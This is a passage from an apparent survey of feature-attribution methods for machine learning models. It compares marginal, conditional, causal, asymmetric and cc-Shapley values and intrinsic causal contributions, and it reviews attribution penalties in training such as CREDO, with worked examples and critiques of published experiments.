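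The conditional Shapley value draws hidden inputs from their distribution among people who share the revealed values. People with a status of 1 have an average education of 2, so $v(\{S\}) = 2$. Status contributes 2 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, so it receives the average of 1, as does education.

The causal Shapley value sets the revealed inputs by intervention and lets the inputs downstream of them respond:

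$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)].$$

Nothing influences status in this model, so $do(S = 1)$ has the same consequences as observing $S = 1$. The result is again 1 for each input.

The asymmetric Shapley value drops the orders in which an effect comes before its cause. Here that leaves only the order with status before education, so status receives the full 2.

| | Status | Education |
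|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 |
| Causal | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric | 2 | 0 |
| Total effect of moving the input from 0 to its value | 2 | 2 |

In each of the first four rows, the scores add up to 2, the amount to be explained. The total effects add up to 4, because intervening on either input alone produces the whole change.

### The case for breaking the dependence

Much of the argument concerned SHAP, a software package for Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined the value of a set of inputs by the conditional average. Because that average is hard to estimate, they assumed the inputs were roughly independent and computed the marginal average instead. Aas and two coauthors considered this a weakness and in 2019 published better estimates of the conditional distribution. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average should have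 been the definition, so a more faithful estimate of the conditional average would make SHAP worse.

Their argument rests on the separation, described earlier, between a person's real features and the numbers that someone feeds to the algorithm. Overwriting some of the numbers leaves the rest at their usual joint distribution. For any set $T$ of overwritten inputs this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\text{rest}})],$$

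where the average on the right runs over the ordinary distribution of the other inputs. This is the marginal rule. The only causal fact it needs is that the inputs determine the output, so the analyst doesn't have to know how status and education are related in the world.

Janzing and colleagues also show that the conditional rule can give credit to an input that the function ignores. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where the inputs are fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, that always agree. Revealing $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from one half to 1, because it implies $x_1 = 1$. The conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ is therefore one quarter, whereas its marginal value is zero because changing $x_2$ cannot change the output.

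This objection applies only partly to causal Shapley values. Suppose the income network returned status instead of education, and $S$ and $U$ both had a variance of 1. Someone with an education of 2 would then have an expected status of 0.8, and the conditional rule would give education a score of 0.4. The causal rule would give it zero, because sending someone to university does not change the family they came from. An input that the network ignores can still have a nonzero causal Shapley value, as status does in the original example, but only if it influences another input that the network uses.

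Janzing and colleagues ran their experiments on linear functions, taking an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. In one set, they drew 1,000 samples of three or ten correlated Gaussian inputs in each of 1,000 runs and gave some inputs a coefficient of zero. In another, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 measurements in a dataset of smartphone movements and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. The marginal values came closer to the stated contributions, but the comparison is circular because the marginal rule computes exactly that formula for a linear function. In the running example, the formula sets the true contribution of status to zero, which is the point in dispute. The experiments do show that the two rules give clearly different results on realistic data.

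Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. That fits the example, where the zero for status answers an auditor's question about the program but would mislead a sociologist who studies how families pass on advantage.

### The case for letting other features respond

Heskes and colleagues accept the formal argument but not the separation between inputs and real features. They point out that with this separation, the scores can represent only direct effects. They use bicycle rental as an example. Suppose a model predicts rentals from temperature alone, and it is 13 degrees Celsius on one day in fall and on another in winter. The marginal values are the same for both predictions, although 13 degrees is cold for the fall day and warm for the winter day. The normal temperature depends on the season, and Heskes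 and colleagues appeal to norm theory in psychology, according to which people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal.

Frye, Rowat and Feige had pursued the same aim with asymmetric Shapley values. According to Heskes and colleagues, their method combines two separate choices: it allows only feature orders in which known causes precede their effects, and it conditions by observation rather than by intervention. Heskes and colleagues argue that intervening is enough to bring in causal knowledge and that restricting the orders is optional.

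They test this on four causal models with the same association between two features. Applied to the income example, the models give the following scores for status, with education receiving the rest of the 2:

| Score of status | Status causes education | Education causes status | Hidden common cause | Each influences the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
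| Causal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, by observation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, by intervention | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional scores do not change with the causal model. The asymmetric values of Frye and his coauthors are wrong when a hidden common cause produces the association between the two features. The features then have no causal order, and conditioning on status credits it for education, which it did not cause. Both versions that intervene give status zero credit, which is correct.

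Heskes and colleagues leave the choice between the symmetric and asymmetric versions to the context. Some psychological work suggests that people assign credit mainly to the first cause in a chain of events, which favors the asymmetric version. But the asymmetric version is unstable. For example, suppose a network returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a score of one quarter. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes nothing about the data or the network, but the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first input and one half for the second, while the symmetric scores stay the same.

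### Estimating causal Shapley values

If the causal graph is complete and has no latent confounders, the earlier product formula for interventions gives the distribution of the hidden inputs. Few analysts can draw a complete graph, so Heskes and colleagues require only that the analyst sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state whether the dependence within each group comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. With a hidden common cause, setting one feature does not affect the others in its group, whereas with mutual influence, their distribution changes as it would if that feature's value had been observed. The calculation then needs only conditional distributions, which existing code for conditional Shapley values can supply.

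Heskes and colleagues tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012, with a model built from decision trees. They placed the long-term trend first, the season second and four weather variables last. Marginal values attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature, while causal values attributed much more to the season. Two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, had temperatures of 13 and 13.27 degrees and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal explanations for both days were nearly the same. Asymmetric values gave the season most of the weight, and causal values fell between the marginal and asymmetric ones.

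Heskes and colleagues call the last of these explanations sensible, but their experiment included no other standard for judging it, and they say that user studies should follow. Their estimates also assume that the features are jointly Gaussian, which cannot be true here because the season is represented by the sine and cosine of the date, and these lie on a circle.

Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, used causal Shapley values to explain a model of case rates in US counties, and tested how much the assumed causal order affected the results. They sorted 13 social and economic measures into groups and shuffled the groups into 20 random orders. The share of non-white residents, population density and average commuting time remained the three most important measures, while the scores of the others varied more. Banerjee and colleagues see this as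 a sign of robustness. It can also mean that the causal order had little effect on which measures ranked highest. It does not show that those measures caused infections, because the scores describe a model's predictions.

### Why a causal Shapley value is not an average causal effect

Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose the inputs in $T$ have already been set and input $i$ comes next. The direct part is

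$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_T, x_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(x_T)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(x_T)],$$

which replaces $X_i$ by its value and leaves the distribution of the remaining inputs unchanged. The indirect part then lets those inputs respond:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_T, x_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(x_T, x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, x_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(x_T)].$$

Averaging each part over all feature orders splits the Shapley value into direct and indirect parts. In the running example, the score of status is entirely indirect and that of education is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part because their calculation has no second step.

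The direct and indirect parts always sum to the total effect, unlike the effects Pearl defined, because the indirect part is measured with the input at its new value instead of its baseline. Any interaction between an input and its mediators is therefore counted in the indirect part. This is one of the two conventions for splitting a total effect.

The average over orders is also what separates a causal Shapley value from an average causal effect. When status comes first, its contribution is $\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(S = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f] = 2$. This is an ACE with the average prediction as its baseline, provided that education can respond. When education comes first, the contribution of status is

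$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(E = 2, S = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(E = 2)] = 0,$$

because the earlier intervention holds education at 2. The causal Shapley value of 1 is the average of a total effect and a controlled direct effect. Heskes and colleagues write that each score aims to estimate the total effect of a feature. That holds for the contribution of an input that comes first, but not for the average.

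The difference grows with the number of mediators in the data. Suppose the records also include every stage of schooling between status and final education, making $n$ inputs in a chain, and that this person's value at each stage is exactly what we would expect from the previous one. Whichever input comes first accounts for the whole change of 2, so each input's score is $2/n$. With ten inputs, the score of status falls to 0.2, although its total effect is still 2.

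Reddy and colleagues later scored several methods against known total effects on synthetic data. Causal Shapley values had the largest average error, 0.26, followed by IG with 0.11. At least part of the 0.26 is probably because causal Shapley values and total effects are different quantities. In the running example, even a perfectly calculated causal Shapley value would differ from the total effect of status by half.

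### Combinations of inputs that do not occur

Marginal values require the network's output for combinations of inputs that may not exist. Suppose $U$ is always close to zero, so education is almost exactly $2S$. To compute the marginal value of status, the analyst pairs a status of 1 with the education of people from the poorest families. The training data contain no such person, so the network's output for that combination is largely arbitrary.

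A second network shows how much this can matter. It computes $3e - 4s$, which is almost equal to $e$ whenever education is close to $2S$. The two networks therefore agree on nearly every real person, but several of their attributions differ:

| Scores of status and education | Network returns $e$ | Network returns $3e - 4s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 2 | −4 and 6 |
| Conditional | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
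| Causal | 1 and 1 | −1 and 3 |
| Asymmetric | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

One reply is to average only over combinations that occur in the data. According to Heskes and colleagues, this is why Frye and his coauthors condition by observation. The scores then hardly depend on how a network behaves on other combinations. But they can't show that the second network subtracts status, which an auditor might want to know.

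Janzing and colleagues distinguish inputs from real features, which suggests the opposite reply. An algorithm has an output for every input, and $-4$ and $6$ correctly describe what happens when someone changes one input to the second network. This is convincing for someone who wants to test the software or predict its response to manipulated entries. It helps less with questions about real applicants, because training did little to determine the network's behavior on the input combinations that produced those scores.

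Causal Shapley values solve only part of the problem. When the analyst sets status, education follows and the combination is realistic. When the analyst sets education, status keeps its usual distribution, so the second network receives inputs that pair an education of 2 with every possible status. A scholarship program could create such people, so the intervention makes sense in the real world, but it is less certain that the network's predictions for them are meaningful.

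The asymmetric values avoid these combinations because causes always come first and their effects follow from them. Without a hidden common cause, intervening and observing also give the same result for every set of inputs that arises in such an order. This explains why the two asymmetric versions were almost indistinguishable in the rental data.

### Collider bias and cc-Shapley

Conditioning on other features causes a further problem when some features are consequences of the outcome. *cc-Shapley* illustrates it with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$:

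$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

In this model, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrates average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast does not affect whether a patient has diabetes. But glucose is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes. With a glucose reading of 120, the probability of diabetes is about 0.5% for a patient who ate 60 units of carbohydrates and about 74% for one who ate 20, because the larger breakfast can account for the reading without diabetes.

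Conventional Shapley values reflect this association. In the rise from 15% to 74% for the patient who ate 20 units, they attribute 0.24 to glucose and 0.36 to the small breakfast. Someone who read the 0.36 as a causal effect would conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

The name cc-Shapley stands for causal context Shapley. The method observes the feature under study but sets the features that serve as its context:

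$$I_{do(T)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(T)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T)].$$

The Shapley weights then combine these terms over all contexts $T$. If a doctor sets the patient's glucose to 120 by infusion, neither the reading nor breakfast contains any information about diabetes, so carbohydrates receive zero. Glucose keeps its 0.24, because nothing in the model influences breakfast and setting breakfast has the same result as observing it. The scores no longer add up to the 0.59 change in the prediction.

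*cc-Shapley* compares one feature's regression coefficient with and without a second feature as context, in 3,000 random linear models of eight features each. Where the second feature acted almost only as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, but intervening on it left the coefficient nearly unchanged. In a synthetic diabetes model, conventional Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley values reversed the sign. In a test on measurements of eight proteins, with one as the outcome, cc-Shapley values stayed closer than conventional ones to the importance of each protein on its own. This is weaker evidence, because single-feature importance isn't a ground truth, and the method reduces to it by construction when the context influences neither the feature nor the outcome.

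cc-Shapley needs a causal graph without latent confounders and fits two new models for every feature and context. It explains the real outcome rather than a given network's output, since only the outcome appears in its formula. A network trained to predict diabetes from carbohydrates ($C$) and glucose ($G$) lowers its prediction as $C$ rises at a fixed glucose level. A negative score for carbohydrates therefore describes that network correctly, although it is wrong about the disease. In the income example, if income equals education, cc-Shapley gives status and education 1 each, the same as the causal values. The two approaches give different values when the data contain consequences of the outcome.

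### Intrinsic causal contributions

All the values so far measure what happens when an input takes its value, regardless of how it got that value. Janzing and several other coauthors have also proposed the intrinsic causal contribution (ICC), which separates the variation a feature adds from the variation it passes on. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied ICC to neural networks in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*. They explain it with a relay race in which runner A hands over late to B, and B hands over late to C. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the time B lost, excluding the delay inherited from A.

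To calculate it, one writes every feature as a function of the independent noise terms in the SCM. Let $U_I$ be the noise terms of the features in a set $I$, and $\hat{Y}$ the network's output. The share of the output's variance that these terms explain is

$$\varphi(I) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid U_I])}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})},$$

and the contribution of feature $j$ in the context $I$ is $\varphi(I \cup \{j\}) - \varphi(I)$. Saha and colleagues average this over all orders of the features, as in a Shapley value, or only over the orders in which causes come first. Either way the contributions add up to 1. Unlike the scores above, they describe a whole population rather than one prediction.

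In the running example, the output is $2S + U$. If $S$ and $U$ each have a variance of 1, the output has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from status and 1 from the noise in education. The intrinsic contribution of status is therefore 80% and that of education is 20%, although the network reads only education.

The noise terms are not in the data, so Saha and colleagues train a causal normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns independent noise into features in the order given by the causal graph. They assume no latent confounders. Different flows that fit the data may recover the noise on different scales, but they prove that this does not affect the contributions. To estimate $\varphi(I)$, they draw two batches of noise, move the terms in $I$ from one batch to the other, regenerate the features and measure how much the network's output changes. If the features are independent,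 the contributions reduce to Sobol' indices, a standard way of dividing a model's variance among its inputs.

They tested the method on synthetic data, the fuel consumption of cars and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. They set the inputs that each method ranked as unimportant to zero and measured the change in the output, where a smaller change was better. On the synthetic data, eight of the nine methods tied, including both versions of ICC. On the car data, both versions scored 2.52, against 2.72 for the best competitor, and on COMPAS they scored 5.18 and 5.17, against 5.48. This test suits ICC poorly because zeroing an input while holding the others fixed measures its direct effect on the output, and ICC is also meant to count its effect through other inputs.

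On COMPAS, ICC ranked recidivism first or second, while most other methods gave it little weight. To investigate, Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three features alone. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.897 for age, 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offenses. These differences are too small to settle the ranking, and F1 scores measure predictive value rather than causal contribution.

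The synthetic data allow a stricter check, because Saha and colleagues took the equations from Reddy and colleagues:

$$W \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1),\quad Z = \tfrac{W}{2} + N_Z,\quad X = -W - Z + N_X,\quad Y = X^3 + \log Z^2 + N_Y.$$

The noise terms follow $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$. Both versions of ICC gave $W$ a negligible score. Saha and colleagues say this matches expectations, because $Y$ depends on $W$ only through $X$ and $Z$.

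By their own definition, $W$ should not score near zero. It corresponds to runner A, who inherits no delay and is responsible for everything that starts with him. Substituting the equation for $Z$ gives $X = -1.5\,W - N_Z + N_X$, so $W$ accounts for about 90% of the variance of $X$ if 0.1 is a standard deviation. A larger $W$ lowers $X^3$ and raises $\log Z^2$, and these effects on $Y$ would have to cancel for the score to be near zero, but they cancel only in part. The average of $Y$ is about $-5.9$ at $W = 0$, $-3.5$ at $W = 0.5$ and $-4.9$ at $W = 1$. For a network that has learned the true averages, $W$ accounts for roughly a quarter of the output's variance, or closer to a tenth if 0.1 is a variance. The Shapley version can only be larger, because it also gives $W$ part of any interaction.

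A second algorithm in the appendix would produce a score near zero. It applies to the version with causes first and needs no flow, because it swaps observed columns, not noise terms, between two batches of data. If it swaps the column for $W$, then $X$ and $Z$ keep their old values, and a network that ignores $W$ returns the same output. The estimate for $W$ is then zero, however strongly $W$ influences the other two features. In the income example, the algorithm would give status 0 instead of 80%. The theorem behind it allows the analyst to condition on observed features, which preserves their dependence, but swapping columns breaks that dependence.

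However, Saha and colleagues write that they fitted a flow to each dataset to calculate the contributions, which indicates that the published scores of both versions came from the flow. If so, the scores could be low because the flow failed to reproduce the influence of $W$ on $X$ and $Z$. A measure of direct effects should give $W$ a negligible score, so such a score is not evidence that the procedure measured intrinsic contributions.

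## Training penalties on attributions, 2017 to 2022

The methods described so far explain a trained network without changing its weights. If an explanation shows that the network relies on something it should ignore, the developer still has to correct the network. From 2017, researchers tried to do this by adding a penalty on attributions to the training loss, so that training favored networks whose explanations agreed with expert knowledge.

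### The loss and its derivative

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form of such a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{exp}\big(\xi(f, X, Y), \tilde{E}\big).$$

The first term measures prediction error. In the second term, $\xi$ is an attribution method, $\tilde{E}$ contains the attributions the expert wants, and $\mathcal{L}_{exp}$ grows with the distance between the two. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy can be traded for a better explanation.

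Training adjusts the weights by following the derivative of the loss, so the attribution method must be differentiable. Many attributions are derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. For these, the software computes the input gradient in one backward pass and differentiates it with respect to the weights in another. For example, a network with one hidden neuron, $f(x) = v\max(0, wx)$, has the input gradient $vw$ when $wx$ is positive. A penalty of $(vw)^2$ has the derivative $2vw^2$ with respect to $v$, so the penalty pushes $v$ toward zero and makes the output less sensitive to $x$. Drucker and LeCun had penalized input gradients in 1992 to help networks generalize, but they penalized all inputs alike.

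### Input gradients and expected gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the penalty only to inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant. Their annotation $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. With $\hat{y}_{nk}$ as the predicted probability of class $k$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2.$$

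They chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

One of their tests used images of handwritten digits with a small gray square in a corner. During training the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. With a penalty on attribution to the squares, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same architecture achieves on digits without squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equal. They did not choose it by accuracy on validation data, as developers usually do, because those data often contain the same misleading pattern as the training data.

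A gradient can be zero even though the input matters, as with the earlier function $1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$ at $x = 2$, and a gradient penalty then has no effect. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore penalized a version of integrated gradients. Their expected gradients method draws the baseline $x'$ from the training data $D$ and picks a random point on the line between baseline and input:

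$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\Big].$$

During training, one draw per example is enough because the errors average out over many examples. This adds one gradient calculation per step, far fewer than IG would need.

Erion and colleagues also dropped the requirement to state a target for each input. Their penalties encourage relations between attributions, such as similar attributions for neighboring pixels or related genes. A network trained with a penalty based on known gene interactions was better than all the alternatives at predicting how leukemia patients' cells respond to drugs. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients gave no significant gain, and neither did basing it on a randomized gene network. On a set of small photographs, a penalty that smoothed attributions made the classifier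 more robust to noise but lowered its test accuracy from 93% to 85%.

None of this work distinguished direct from total effects. An input gradient holds the other inputs fixed, so a penalty on it applies only to the input's direct effect.

### CREDO: stating a causal prior

Kancheti and colleagues presented CREDO (Causal Regularization using Domain Priors) at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their example is a network that predicts body mass index from habits such as running and calorie intake. If the training data include mostly people who run a lot and eat a lot, the network may learn that eating more lowers body mass. An expert knows this is wrong but cannot write down the correct function.

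CREDO needs an expert to supply only a property of the true causal effect, called a domain prior. The expert can state that an input has no effect, that its effect always rises or falls, or that it follows a certain curve. For example, $g(t) = at^2$ represents a U-shaped drug response, and $g(t) = bt^2 - at^3$ represents diminishing returns. If the expert knows the shape but not the constants, the developer trains networks with different constants and keeps those with the best validation accuracy. For a straight line, 10 to 20 candidate slopes are usually enough. The objection that Ross and colleagues raised applies here, because a misleading pattern in the validation data would favor the wrong slope.

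The penalty compares slopes. For a network with one output and $N$ training examples $x^j$, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{i \in M}\Big|\frac{\partial f(x^j)}{\partial x_i} - g_i'(x_i^j)\Big| - \epsilon\Big\},$$

where $M$ contains the inputs with a prior and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. A classifier has one such comparison for each class. If the prior is no effect, $g_i'$ is zero and the penalty is close to that of Ross and colleagues, except that it uses absolute values instead of squares. Matching slopes spares the expert from stating absolute levels or choosing a baseline. It also avoids computing the average output under every intervention during training.

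### From a slope to a causal effect

Let $T$ be the input with the prior, $Z$ its mediators and $W$ the remaining inputs. Kancheti and colleagues average the controlled direct effect over the values at which the other inputs could be held:

$$CDE(t) = \mathbb{E}_{Z,W}[f(t, Z, W)] - \mathbb{E}_{Z,W}[f(t^*, Z, W)].$$

The second term does not depend on $t$, so differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\,CDE(t)}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{Z,W}\Big[\frac{\partial f(t, Z, W)}{\partial t}\Big].$$

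The average input gradient is therefore the slope of the controlled direct effect, the same effect that Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated after training. Like marginal Shapley values, it requires no causal graph.

The penalty is stricter than the definition because it compares the slope at every training example instead of the average. In the income network $f(s, e) = 3s + e + se$, the slope in status is $3 + e$. Average education is zero, so the controlled direct effect already has a slope of 3. A prior with slope 3 would still penalize the network for everyone whose education differs from the average, and training would shrink the interaction between status and education.

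For the natural direct effect, CREDO evaluates the same gradient with the mediators at the values they would have under the baseline. For the total effect it uses the total derivative, which also follows the change through the mediators:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial t} + \sum_{k}\frac{\partial f}{\partial Z^k}\,\frac{dZ^k}{dt}.$$

In the income example, education rises by 2 for each unit of status, so the total derivative is $(3 + e) + 2(1 + s)$. This averages $5 + 4s$ when education responds to status, and integrating it from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ gives 7, the total effect found earlier. If education stays at the value it would have under $S = 0$, the gradient with respect to status averages 3, which is the natural direct effect.

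Both calculations require the part of the causal graph that contains the mediators, and both assume that no latent confounder affects both the input and its mediators. In the experiments, Kancheti and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each mediator outside the network.

### Removing a direct effect of status

A linear network shows what happens when the prior forbids a direct effect. Suppose past incomes followed $I = 3S + E$, with $E = 2S + U$ as before, and $S$ and $U$ each have variance 1. The network computes $f(s, e) = as + be$. Ordinary training finds $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ and makes no errors.

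For any given $a$, the education weight that fits the data best is $b = 1 + 0.4(3 - a)$, which leaves a mean squared error of $0.2(3 - a)^2$. With the penalty $\lambda|a|$ and no tolerance, training therefore minimizes $0.2(3 - a)^2 + \lambda|a|$. The solution is $a = 3 - 2.5\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 1.2$, where $a$ reaches zero, and $a = 0$ for larger $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Direct effect of status, $a$ | Effect of education, $b$ | Total effect of status, $a + 2b$ | Mean squared error |
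|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

A squared penalty $\lambda a^2$ would give $a = 3/(1 + 5\lambda)$, which becomes small but never reaches zero.

The direct effect of status disappears, but its total effect falls only from 5 to 4.4. People of high status tend to have more education, so the network recovers most of the lost information by giving education a weight of 2.2, more than twice its true effect of 1. The effect of education is therefore wrong even though the prior for status is correct. If the expert also fixes the slope of education at 1, the total effect of status falls to 2 and the mean squared error rises to 9.

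Forbidding a total effect of status instead would produce the earlier network $e - 2s$, in which the direct and indirect effects cancel. Two applicants with the same education but different status would then get different predictions. The developer therefore has to decide which effect is objectionable before choosing the penalty.

### Results on twelve datasets

Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on four synthetic datasets with known graphs and eight real ones. They drew each network's effect curves with the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues and measured the distance to the prior. The table gives some of the results for controlled direct effects, with the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the curves:

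| Dataset | Input and prior | RMSE, ordinary training | RMSE, CREDO | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sangiovese (grape yield, synthetic) | Potassium, no effect | 0.216 | 0.000 | 82.95% | 82.60% |
| Mehra (rainfall, synthetic) | Latitude, inverted V | 0.309 | 0.045 | 80.75% | 82.00% |
| Asia (lung disease, synthetic) | Lung cancer, rising | 0.858 | 0.265 | 85.20% | 85.20% |
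| COMPAS (reoffending) | African American, no effect | 0.055 | 0.016 | 67.90% | 67.09% |
| Auto MPG (fuel economy) | Displacement, falling | 1.144 | 0.212 | 88.05% | 87.34% |
| Boston (house prices) | Number of rooms, rising | 0.994 | 0.036 | 88.2% | 85.30% |
| Adult (income) | Gender, no effect | 0.321 | 0.005 | 80.72% | 81.2% |

On Sachs, the remaining synthetic dataset, the errors for five inputs with no effect fell from between 0.020 and 0.103 to at most 0.001.

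In the Sangiovese data, potassium influences the yield only through other variables, so its direct effect should be zero and its total effect slightly different from zero. The error fell from 0.043 to 0.000 for the natural direct effect and from 0.303 to 0.016 for the total effect, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point in each case.

On the real datasets, the true effect is unknown, so these errors are measured against the prior itself, whose constants were chosen by validation accuracy. A lower error therefore shows that the penalty brought the network closer to the prior, but doesn't show that the network learned the true effect. On the synthetic datasets, the true effect is known independently of the prior, but the priors were correct by construction.

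Some results got worse. On the Mehra dataset, the error for the natural direct effect of latitude rose from 0.309 to 0.400. For ozone in the same dataset, the RMSE of the direct effect fell from 0.588 to 0.011, but the Fréchet distance, another measure of how far apart two curves are, rose from 0.062 to 0.991. The Fréchet distance cannot exceed the largest vertical gap between the curves, and an RMSE of 0.011 makes a gap of almost 1 unlikely, so the two measures were probably computed from curves on different scales.

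Kancheti and colleagues also added random noise to the test inputs. With a noise variance of 1, accuracy on Auto MPG was 79.74% for CREDO and 68.35% for ordinary training, a difference of about nine cars in a test set of some 80. With a variance of 0.2, ordinary training was slightly better. On Sangiovese, CREDO led by 0.55 to 1.6 points at all three noise levels. Kancheti and colleagues credit CREDO's gains to the causal effects that the network learned, but smaller gradients alone can make a network less sensitive to noise, and they did not test a network with an equally strong penalty and no causal content.

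### Wrong priors and remaining influence

CREDO assumes that the expert's prior is correct. On heart disease data, it matched whatever rising slope the developers assumed for cholesterol. Accuracy is only a weak check on the prior. In a synthetic test with a true slope of 2, the correct prior gave the best accuracy, 87.60%, but ordinary training reached 87.00% and no assumed slope between 1 and 3 scored below 86.35%. On US medical spending data, forcing the prediction to rise with a slope of 2 in race, where the prior should have been zero, lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

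A correct prior of zero can also leave large differences between groups. For house prices in Boston, CREDO reduced the direct effect of the share of Black residents from 0.10 to 0.00 and the effect of the share of low-status residents from 0.39 to 0.23. The demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in the rate of favorable predictions, fell only from 0.86 to 0.66. An algorithm designed to reduce that gap brought it down to 0.45, but it was less accurate than CREDO (77.50% versus 86.27%) and raised the direct effect of the share of Black residents to 0.18.

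Another weakness is that a gradient penalty applies only at the training examples. Suppose an input $t$, such as gender, takes only the values 0 and 1, and the network's output as a function of $t$ is $3t^2 - 2t^3$. The slope is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, yet changing $t$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The penalty does not rule this out, though the flat curves that Kancheti and colleagues measured for race and gender suggest that it did not happen in their networks.

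Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, extend the penalty to a neighborhood of each example. They vary the irrelevant inputs within a set distance and penalize the largest gradient found there. Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so they estimate it by random sampling or by a search, or compute an upper bound on it. They compared their methods with the penalty of Ross and colleagues by the accuracy in each dataset's worst group, where relying on the misleading pattern does the most harm:

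| Training | Digits with gray squares | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.39% | 51.66% | 52.53% |
| Penalty at the training examples | 85.43% | 63.00% | 64.80% |
| Upper bound over a neighborhood | 94.70% | 71.52% | 82.25% |

The penalty at the training examples helped in all three cases, and bounding the gradient over a neighborhood helped more. The results for real images varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points for the simple penalty on plants. Ghitu and colleagues also used natural photographs to measure how sensitive networks were to the relevant parts of an image compared with the irrelevant ones. The score rose from 48.48 to 51.56 with the simple penalty and to 68.51 with the search-based version.

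### Better explanations without better behavior

Dembinsky and colleagues tested directly whether an attribution penalty changes what a network relies on. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three misleading cues: a colored patch, a background related to the class, or a tint over the whole image. They trained some networks with a penalty on attributions outside the garment, or with one that aligned the attributions with the garment's outline. They trained others without an attribution penalty but added images that showed only the garment to the training data.

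The attribution penalties increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they improved accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the garment alone improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each method by its accuracy on images with random cues, which a developer would not normally have, so the small gain was not due to a poor choice of $\lambda$.

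They also showed the networks images that contained only the garment or only the cue. Training on the garment alone shifted reliance toward it most consistently, as long as masking could remove the cue. The tint was harder to handle because it also covered the garment. Attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. The improvement in the explanations was partly specific to the method used in training. It carried over well to other gradient-based attributions but less well to methods that hide parts of the image.

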